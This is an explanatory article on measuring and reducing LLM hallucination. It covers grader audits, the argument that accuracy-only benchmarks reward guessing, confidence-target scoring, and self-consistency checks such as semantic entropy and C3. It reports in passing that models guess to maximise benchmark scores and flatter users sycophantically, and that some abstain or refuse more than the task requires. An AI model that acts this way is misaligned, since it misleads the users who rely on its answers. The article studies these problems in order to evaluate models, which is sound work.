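It is more useful as a test of graders. Monperrus gave five models each biography and a list of every false statement he had found across all the biographies, then asked which of those statements the biography contained. The table compares their answers with his own marks. Precision is the share of the errors a grader reported that he had also marked, recall is the share of the errors he marked that the grader found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

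| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |

Even when given the list, GPT-5.2 was wrong more than a third of the time when it reported an error. Models that wrote accurately did not necessarily grade accurately. Gemini 3 Pro was the best grader although its own biography of Monperrus contained four errors, while GPT-4o mini wrote an error-free biography and was the worst grader. In ordinary use, a grader has the harder task of finding errors that haven't been listed, and Monperrus notes that his method can't detect new ones.

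FACTS Grounding reports a larger audit, which compared 13 combinations of grader model and instructions with human ratings of 320 answers. The published percentages imply that people judged 252 answers faithful to the document and 68 unfaithful. The table converts the results for three graders into counts and adds a hypothetical grader that approves every answer.

| Grader | Unfaithful answers caught, out of 68 | Faithful answers rejected, out of 252 | Agreement with people |
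|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5, new instructions | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | 10 | 3 | 81% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 79% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades matched people's judgments most often, but it missed 58 of the 68 unfaithful answers. The team therefore chose graders by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful answers so that the smaller group counts equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 scored highest, at about 65 out of 100 each. Using graders from two companies also limits the effect of any model favouring its own answers.

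Both graders still reject many faithful answers. If they made errors on the leaderboard at the rates found in the audit, a model that was always faithful would score about 83% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73% with GPT-5, or 78% on average. The best Grounding score at launch, 74.2%, would be close to that maximum. However, the audit rates can't apply equally to every model, because even a model whose answers were all unfaithful would then score about 42%, and o4-mini scored 29.3%. This may be partly because the graders disqualified answers that avoided the request. The leaderboard's margins of error, about two points for most models on Grounding, are therefore probably too narrow.

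## The view that the scoring of ordinary benchmarks should change

In a 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai and colleagues doubt that better hallucination tests will achieve much while the benchmarks developers care about most reward guessing. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, leads to false statements even if the text contains no errors. Later training could in principle correct this, but accuracy scores give developers a reason to let models keep guessing.

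### From judging statements to making them

Take all the plausible texts a model could produce and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues then imagine a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts from the source that supplies the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the quiz. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. They prove that

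err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the quiz it gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more wrong answers than valid ones. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the source.

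Suppose the only question is the birthday of someone the training data never mentioned. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the quiz. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often the model names a wrong date.

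The proof treats two kinds of quiz mistake separately. If the model labels an error valid, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the model labels valid texts invalid, it has given them little probability. When δ is small, the model must put about as much probability on texts below the threshold as the source does. Valid texts below the threshold can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to errors.

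A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but the bound still holds because δ is then large unless the source is full of such replies. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions.

The theorem therefore applies to well-calibrated models that have only been pretrained, and doesn't show that released chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions, using a calculator for sums and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Abstaining doesn't require a very capable model either. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

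### Facts that appear only once

How often a model faces a question like the birthday one depends on how many facts are missing from its training data. This can be estimated from the number of facts that appear in the data exactly once. Suppose a training set has ten statements about birthdays: four about one person, three about another, and one each about three more people. Three of the ten statements are about someone mentioned only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share, 30%, as an estimate of the chance that the next statement would be about someone new. The model would have to guess that person's birthday, even if it had memorised the five in the training set.

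Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for facts with no pattern, where each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. If a share sr of N training examples are facts seen only once, then with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The corrections matter unless the data set is very large. With δ at zero, the guaranteed floor is about 18% for 100 million statements but only about 8% for one million.

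The floor also assumes that questions come up as often in use as they do in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails, but there could be fewer if users asked mostly about famous people.

Facts that appear only once in training data explain only some hallucinations. Country capitals appear there many times, and models rarely get them wrong, as the theory predicts. But books and articles also tend to be mentioned repeatedly, and invented references have been a prominent problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model causes these errors, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

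### When a blank and a wrong answer both score zero

The second half of the argument is about what happens after pretraining. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model gets the highest expected score by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. Guessing a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining always scores 0. MMLU's lettered options create the same incentive, which applies equally to free-text answers and to models that can search the web. Because developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, Kalai and colleagues expect guessing to persist even when a developer has ways to reduce it.

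To see how common this scoring is, they examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in June 2025.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH | None |
| HELM Capabilities | WildBench | Partial |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, BBH, MATH (level 5), MuSR | None |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | None |
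| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam | None |

Even WildBench, which uses real users' chats, may reward hallucination. Under its scoring instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

The survey covered only ten benchmarks and is now dated. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, HELM's leaderboards no longer add evaluations, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index now gives some weight to avoiding hallucination. Still, nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining, including some of the most widely quoted.

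In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini made almost three times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking-mini but ranked slightly ahead of it on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added a condition in which they prompted both models never to abstain.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
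| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Its accuracy had originally been lower because it abstained, not because it knew less. The questions it skipped were also mostly ones it would have got wrong. When it could abstain, it correctly answered 43% of the questions it attempted. Telling it to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions, but only about six more correct answers.

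None of this measures how much accuracy scores have contributed to hallucination. The argument about guessing shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but it doesn't show how closely developers follow that incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on this test, so developers can resist the incentive.

### The confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target, t, and putting it in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

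q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the target. A target of zero is the same as ordinary accuracy scoring.

The table shows this calculation for three targets. The last two columns apply the rule to the model from the earlier ten-question example. That model answered eight questions, five right and three wrong, with stated confidences from 45% to 95%.

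| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Total if it gives all eight answers | Total if it gives only answers above t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 | −22 | 1 |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. At a target of 0.75, this model scores no higher by following the rule than by answering nothing, because one of the four answers it gives is wrong.

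An equivalent version gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used it in their later experiments because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model the penalty, and doing so in benchmarks that already matter, such as SWE-bench. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses each do well under different scoring, and developers can dispute which scoring is fair. When the penalty is stated as a confidence target, the best policy at every setting is to answer if confidence exceeds the target and abstain otherwise. The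 OpenAI paper calls this behavioural calibration, and evaluators can check it by comparing accuracy and errors at several targets, without asking the model for a percentage.

### Why not just add hallucination tests?

A developer can use a single test to measure and correct some bad habits, such as beginning too many replies with "Certainly", without affecting a model's other scores. But abstaining lowers the score on every benchmark that counts only correct answers, so a developer who improves one hallucination score may lower the model's scores on many better-known benchmarks.

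Kalai and colleagues illustrated this with a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers a SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. The table shows results without and with this check. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores. For the last column, the models were told in the prompt that abstaining would earn half credit, equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors.

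| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check appears to make all four models worse when only accuracy is scored, but better when errors are penalised. It also improved scores under a one-point penalty that the models were not told about, so this part of the experiment supports penalising errors more than it supports stating the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised every model's score without the check, with Grok 4 rising from 0.02 to 0.22.

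The check also raised accuracy slightly when the prompt told models to always guess. That gain came from a different procedure, in which the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

Benchmarks have started to penalise errors, though mostly without stating a target. AA-Omniscience, by Jackson and colleagues, deducts one point for each error, and Kalai and colleagues also cite a net score with the same penalty in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Harvey LAB-AA, which tests AI agents on legal work, is closer to Kalai and colleagues' idea of changing existing benchmarks, because in version 1.1 Artificial Analysis checks every piece of work against the source documents for hallucinations.

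### Who chooses the target

One objection is that people may not want a model that often declines to answer. In the experiment above, Gemini 3 Pro's check prevented 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also ten right ones. A user who can easily verify answers might prefer to see them all. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model trained on stated confidence targets could guess when asked to and abstain otherwise. They concede that users rarely state a target, so developers would still have to choose a default. A model can also give a less specific answer, such as "sometime in autumn" when it isn't sure of the date, and scoring with only three outcomes handles such replies poorly.

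The right target also depends on the use. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues argue that a stated target can be arbitrary, or even random, and still fairly test whether a model adjusts to it. This is a good answer for a benchmark, but they don't try to estimate these harms, so a hospital or law firm still has to decide which results apply to its own work.

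Rankings can change with the target too. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 was last of the four models on accuracy but second with a one-point penalty. When the prompt stated the rule, GPT-5 was just ahead of Grok 4 with no penalty and behind it with a one-point penalty. Reporting results at several targets would show such changes, but leaderboards usually report a single number, and averaging across targets brings back the problem of choosing weights. The penalty for a wrong answer is nine times as large at a target of 0.9 as at 0.5. If evaluators multiply all scores by 1 − t, which doesn't affect when answering raises the expected score, the penalty is only 1.8 times as large.

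### Whether models follow a stated target

The proposal works best if models change their behaviour when the target changes. The four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the target rose, in all cases but one, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero with penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

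*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models' scores fell below zero as the stated penalty rose, particularly on hard tests such as HLE. Instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer did not help.

Models can also abstain when they shouldn't. In an experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models had to abstain from four-option questions when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the rule would have answered everything.

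Moon's study separates the effect of the target from the effect of the wording. It tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a target of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the target should increase abstention or leave it unchanged, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

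Models that abstained on more than 90% of questions had little room to abstain more, but abstention also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions. An evaluator who tested only one target could easily mistake this response to wording for good judgement about uncertainty.

The models' poor estimates of their own confidence don't fully explain the failure. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right and asked them whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the target exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. The study didn't include leading models, which seem to respond more.

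Training may be able to fix this, although researchers have disagreed about whether one model can learn to follow many targets. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty. He, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that an earlier attempt to train a single model failed because of a detail in the training method. The model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. The method also divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread.

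Suppose four answers are right and four are wrong. With a one-point penalty, the scores are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With a nine-point penalty, the scores are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones in both cases, so the model gets the same signal whatever the target. The signal depends on the target only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

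He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the scores at high targets to keep training stable. Their 4-billion-parameter model then abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the highest target of 90%.

The results were much weaker on hard factual questions, where hallucination is a particular concern. On SimpleQA Verified, even the 30-billion-parameter version fell short of its targets by an average of 37 percentage points and scored below zero overall. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which leaves less room to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. But a model that recognised it lacked the facts could have abstained and scored zero.

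## The view that agreement with itself shows when a model can be trusted

The tests described so far need an answer key or a source to check against. Keys are expensive to write and go out of date, and the audits of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam found many mistakes in them. Most questions people ask a model have no key. Some researchers therefore look for warning signs in the model's own answers. A model that has learned when a library opened should give the same year however the question is worded, while one that hasn't may give a different year each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to one factual question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it.

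A model's disagreement with itself is safer evidence than its agreement. If a model gives two incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing which. An answer that the model repeats ten times may be correct, or it may be a mistake the model has learned.

Pres and colleagues make a broader case for comparing answers, arguing that some failures are hard or impossible to see in a single reply. Suppose two users ask a model to judge the same essay, and it praises the essay to the user who hints at liking it and criticises it to the user who hints at disliking it. Either reply could pass as a fair review, so the sycophancy is visible only when the two are compared.

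The rules for consistency depend on what changes between the questions. If only the wording or the user's opinion changes, the answer should stay the same (invariance). If the question changes in a way that matters, the answer should change to match (equivariance). For example, a model that accepts a statement should reject its opposite. Other rules concern whether a model's description of itself matches its behaviour. If a model predicts that it would refuse one request but not another, an evaluator can make both requests to check.

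Pres and colleagues argue that such rules are easier to supply than correct answers, because judging whether two replies agree is easier than writing a good one. A language model can often do the judging. The argument is more convincing for dates than for medical advice, where two sound replies may differ in emphasis.

### Counting votes

Researchers first used agreement to improve answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning before each final answer. They sampled 40 replies to each question, set the reasoning aside and kept the most common final answer. If the final answers are a₁ to aₘ, the method picks the answer a that maximises

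Σ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is majority voting.

The method assumes that many lines of reasoning can lead to the correct answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. In the paper's example, a word problem about selling eggs, two of three replies reach $18 by different routes and the third contains a mistake. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on the mathematics test GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

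Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each reply by the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong replies. Agreement between replies therefore provided information that the probability of any single reply did not.

The size of the majority can also serve as a confidence score. Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year a town library opened. It gives the correct year, 1878, six times, 1887 three times and 1890 once, so the majority score is 60%. Another method is to calculate the share of pairs of answers that match. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 15 agree on 1878 and three on 1887, for a score of 18 out of 45, or 40%. The two methods give different scores for the same answers, so a reader needs to know which one a study used.

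Voting works only when a program can tell that two answers match, as it can with numbers or lettered options. Wang and colleagues note that voting on free text would first require a good way to decide whether two replies agree.

### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Two biographies of the same person rarely match as a whole, even if every claim in both is true, so *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) checks one sentence at a time. It samples several more replies to the same prompt and tests how well they support each sentence of the original reply. In the version that worked best, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence, and the sentence's score is roughly the share of samples that don't.

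In the earlier claim-checking example of the invented botanist Elspeth Rowan, the opening sentence scores 0.1 if nine of ten new biographies also describe a Scottish botanist born in 1902. A score this low suggests that the model knows these facts. The last sentence, which says that Rowan discovered two species of moss, won a gold medal in 1950 and died in 1971, scores 0.9 if only one of the ten biographies supports all of it, even though the year of death is right. *SelfCheckGPT* acknowledges this weakness and suggests splitting sentences into single facts, as FActScore does.

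Unlike FActScore, the method needs no encyclopedia, but it does need a lot of computing. Checking ten sentences against 20 samples takes 200 judgements, in addition to generating the samples. The original test was also narrow, since its 238 passages were all written by GPT-3 and were mostly about individual people.

*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a less compute-intensive check that counts words. It pools the sampled replies with the reply under test and estimates how common each word is in the pool, counting words with very similar meanings together. The estimate is the word's count plus one, divided by the sum of the total word count and the vocabulary size. If "medal" appears in the reply but almost nowhere else, it gets a low probability and the reply looks suspicious. A word count is quick and simple to inspect, but it could easily miss the difference between winning a medal and never winning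 one.

### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Semantic entropy groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other. "It opened in 1878" and "The opening year was 1878" belong together, but "It opened in the 1870s" belongs in a separate group because it doesn't imply the year 1878. A language model, or a smaller program built to detect implication, checks for implication between answers.

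If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The ten answers about the library give the following result.

| Meaning | Number of answers | Share, p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1878 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Opened in 1887 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Opened in 1890 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all mean different things. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of 2.30, and the model would appear to be guessing even if all ten meant the same thing.

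The calculation in the table uses only the text of the answers. The standard version also uses the model's token probabilities to weight the groups. Farquhar and colleagues developed the text-only version because GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, and found it worked about as well.

The grouping step can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some replies gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation, although the exact day would matter for some purposes.

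Long passages need extra steps because a resampled sentence may be about family where the first was about work, which would look like disagreement about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues instead split the passage into claims and have a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times. For the claim that Rowan discovered two species of moss, one question might be how many species Rowan discovered. If the new answers are one, two and three, the original claim is grouped with the answer "two", and the four answers have an entropy of 1.04 out of a possible 1.39. The claim's score is the average entropy over all its questions.

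Semantic entropy is zero for an error that a model repeats every time, such as Model A's answer of 1887 in the earlier town-history example. One way to look for such errors is to alter the question slightly and check whether the answer changes.

### Cross-Contextual Consistency

Wu and colleagues do this with the harmless opening sentences described earlier. In one example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" precedes a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The sentence is on the same subject as the question but doesn't help answer it. They call the measure Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3, and compare the method to cross-examining a witness.

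GPT-4.1 writes the sentences, which are 5 to 15 words long, and a program discards any that are too similar to earlier ones. The model under test then answers 30 times without an added sentence and 30 times with one. C3 compares the two sets of answers as distributions:

C3(x; E) = 1 − D(P(Y | x), P_E(Y | x)).

Here x is the question, E is the set of added sentences, and Y is the model's answer. P(Y | x) is the probability of each answer to the plain question, and P_E(Y | x) is the average probability of each answer when the added sentences come before the question. D is a distance scaled from 0 to 1, so a C3 of 1 means the added sentences made no difference.

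For D, Wu and colleagues mainly use half the square of a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. When answers either match or don't, that square is the sum of the squared changes in each answer's probability. Suppose the probabilities of 1878, 1887 and 1890 are 60%, 30% and 10% for the plain question, and 30%, 30% and 40% with the added sentences. The probabilities change by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so C3 is 1 − ½ × (0.09 + 0 + 0.09), or 0.91.

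They also try a simpler version, the chance that an answer from one set matches an answer from the other. The two versions can give very different results.

| Plain question | With added sentences | C3, main version | C3, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1878 | Always 1887 | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Always 1887 | Always 1887 | 1 | 1 |
| Random choice from 100 years | Random choice from the same 100 years | 1 | 0.01 |

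As the last row shows, a model that guesses completely at random gets a perfect score on the main version, because its guesses have the same spread with and without the added sentences. The simpler version avoids this problem by also penalising disagreement within each set. Wu and colleagues found that the two versions predicted correctness about equally well on short factual questions, so pure guessing may be uncommon, but the simpler version is easier to defend as a measure of trustworthiness.

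The method also depends on the added sentences being neutral. Wu and colleagues tested 26 models on MMLU's high-school statistics questions and found that, on average, the models answered about as many correctly with the sentences as without them. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove every sentence neutral, since some could help and others mislead. C3 can also give a wrong answer full marks, as in the third row of the table, if the model keeps answering 1887 despite the added sentences.

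### Looking for contradictions

A model can give a stable answer to each question and still contradict itself between questions. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025; not the Lin who led the work on TruthfulQA) test for this in comparisons of time, place and family relationship. Given a set of people, they ask the model which person in each pair came first, naming the pair in both orders, and draw an arrow from the earlier person to the later one for each answer. If the answers are consistent, everyone fits on a single timeline with every arrow pointing forward, but if the arrows form a loop, the model has contradicted itself.

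With N people, the inconsistency score is

number of backward arrows / (N(N − 1)/2).

Suppose a model compares Ada, Ben and Cora in pairs, and is asked about each pair in both orders. It always puts Ada before Ben and Ben before Cora, but its answer about Ada and Cora changes with the order of the names. One of the six arrows points backward, and dividing by three gives a score of 33%. If the model had put Cora before Ada both times, two arrows would point backward and the score would be 67%, even though its answers about each pair would agree. A model that always put the first person named first would score 100%.

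Finding the timeline with the fewest backward arrows is very slow for large sets, so Lin and colleagues use an approximation that can overstate the score. A second method, which shifts people along a line until their positions fit the answers as well as possible, gave very similar results, with a correlation of 0.98.

The table shows scores for five of the 12 models. Each set has 20 items. The older figures include obscure medieval writers, while the recent ones include Michael Jackson and Steve Jobs.

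| Model | Books, films and other works | Older figures | Recent figures | US cities, east–west | US cities, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% |

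None of the models was fully consistent on every set, though GPT-4o never contradicted itself about the cities. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves about ten times as often on the older figures as on the recent ones, as one would expect if they were guessing about people they had little information about. Qwen3-235B doesn't fit this pattern, and its results show that a large model can do worse than a small one.

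Lin and colleagues trace many of the east–west errors to negative longitudes, such as deciding whether −82° is east of −91°. But a model that got every such comparison backwards would produce a mirror image of the map and score zero for inconsistency. The errors raised the score only because the models didn't make them every time. Lin and colleagues likewise note that a model could consistently describe a world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

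They also tested models on an invented family of 11 people, supplying ten relationships and asking for the rest. DeepSeek-R1 described one person as both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. The ten relationships determine the correct answers, so the scores on this task, from 2% for o4-mini to 84% for a small DeepSeek model, are ordinary error rates. They measure how well a model reasons from a text more than how consistent it is when there is no answer key.

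### When a model judges its own output

People increasingly use the same model to do a job and to check it, for instance to write code and then review it. The check is of little use if the model applies different standards when writing and reviewing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures this consistency with 12 tests. In each, a model produces something with a stated property and then, in a fresh prompt, has to recognise or apply that property.

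In one test, the model must change a multiple-choice question so that none of the options is right, and add "None of the above" as a new option. The instructions give the example of changing 3 + 5 to 3 + 15 while leaving the options at 8, 9, 10 and 11. The same model then answers the new question, and it has been consistent if it picks "None of the above".

A model that guessed among five options would pass this test 20% of the time, while one that guessed yes or no on most of the other tests would pass half the time. To make the tests comparable, Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for chance:

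corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the "None of the above" test 77% of the time, so its corrected score is (0.77 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance.

Across ten models, the average corrected score was 0.89 when a model had to recognise its own example of a concept, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The average was −0.08 when a model had to give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then recognise that the explanation was incomplete, which models did only 46% of the time. The rest of the time, they either wrote complete explanations despite the instructions or failed to notice the gaps, and the test doesn't show which.

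The correction also doesn't account for a model's tendency to say yes. In the ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" is always the consistent answer, even when the question is whether an example is invalid, so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect corrected score on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to separate consistency from this tendency. Adding questions whose consistent answer is "no" would be a simple first step.

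The tests also leave out many cases. They exclude a multiple-choice question if the model got the original wrong, so the procedure still partly depends on answer keys. The "None of the above" test also excludes questions where the model judges that the new option would make no sense, which happened 25% of the time. In some tests, models refused to write a deliberately bad explanation. The remaining questions therefore differ between models, and there are few of them. The 3,951 cases cover ten models and 12 tests, which averages about 33 per model on each test. In the paper's medical data, the more consistent models were also more prone to known clinical mistakes.

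### Cost and access

The amounts of work below come from the original studies, except for SelfCheckGPT, where the number of samples is up to the user.

| Measure | Kind of self-consistency | Work required | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Repeated runs | 40 replies per question | Text of the replies |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated runs | Several extra replies, each compared with every sentence | Text of the replies |
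| Semantic entropy | Repeated runs | 10 replies per question, grouped by meaning | Text, plus token probabilities for the standard version |
| C3 | Added context, which is close to rewording | 60 replies and 30 added sentences per question | Text of the replies |
| Logical checks | Logical consistency | 380 comparisons for a set of 20 items | Text of the replies |
| Generator-evaluator agreement | Logical consistency | Two main steps per test, plus screening | Text, plus an answer key for multiple-choice questions |

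Outsiders can use all six without access to a model's probabilities, which HELM's calibration measure requires. Generating the replies is only part of the computation. C3's main version compares every pair among 60 answers, or 1,770 pairs per question, and each comparison of free-text answers may require a language model. Wu and colleagues used a small one, Qwen3-8B, whose mistakes affect the score just as a grader's mistakes affect a hallucination rate.

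A smaller model can also write C3's added sentences with little compute. Qwen3-8B produced the 6,000 sentences needed for 200 questions in about 32 minutes on a single graphics processor. Even so, generating 60 replies per question is reasonable for a benchmark but takes a lot of compute for a chatbot answering millions of people. Logical checks take little compute per comparison, but they apply only where the evaluator knows a rule that the answers must obey, such as the rule that if A was born before B, and B before C, then A was born before C.

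### Training models to agree with themselves

Pres and colleagues want developers to use consistency in training as well as in testing. Ordinary training rewards each reply separately. They propose adding a term for the relation between replies, so that training maximises

L(θ) + λ × E[φ].

L(θ) is the usual training objective for a model with settings θ. The consistency score φ, described earlier, is 0 when a reply obeys the rule and −1 when it breaks it. E[φ] is the average score, and λ sets how much consistency counts. If replies break the rule in 30% of cases and λ is 2, the penalty is 0.6. Developers could instead require perfect consistency, or push the model towards the nearest pattern of replies that obeys the rule.

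Pres and colleagues' argument is partly about data. Developers have used much of the text on the public internet, yet models still shift their answers toward what users want to hear and miss the implications of facts they have learned. A consistency rule can provide a training signal without new correct answers. Pres and colleagues also hope that training on some rules would make models more consistent in general, just as training on some instructions taught models to follow others. Their position paper offers this as a possibility to test.

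Pres and colleagues discuss several objections. To prevent the excessive caution mentioned earlier, they would train for helpfulness at the same time. Consistency could also make a model rigid where its answer should depend on context, and they consider it an open question how serious this problem would be. They cite experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse. Another objection is that researchers have often built structure into models by hand, only for larger, more general models to outperform them. Pres and colleagues reply that their rules apply to a model's behaviour, not its design.

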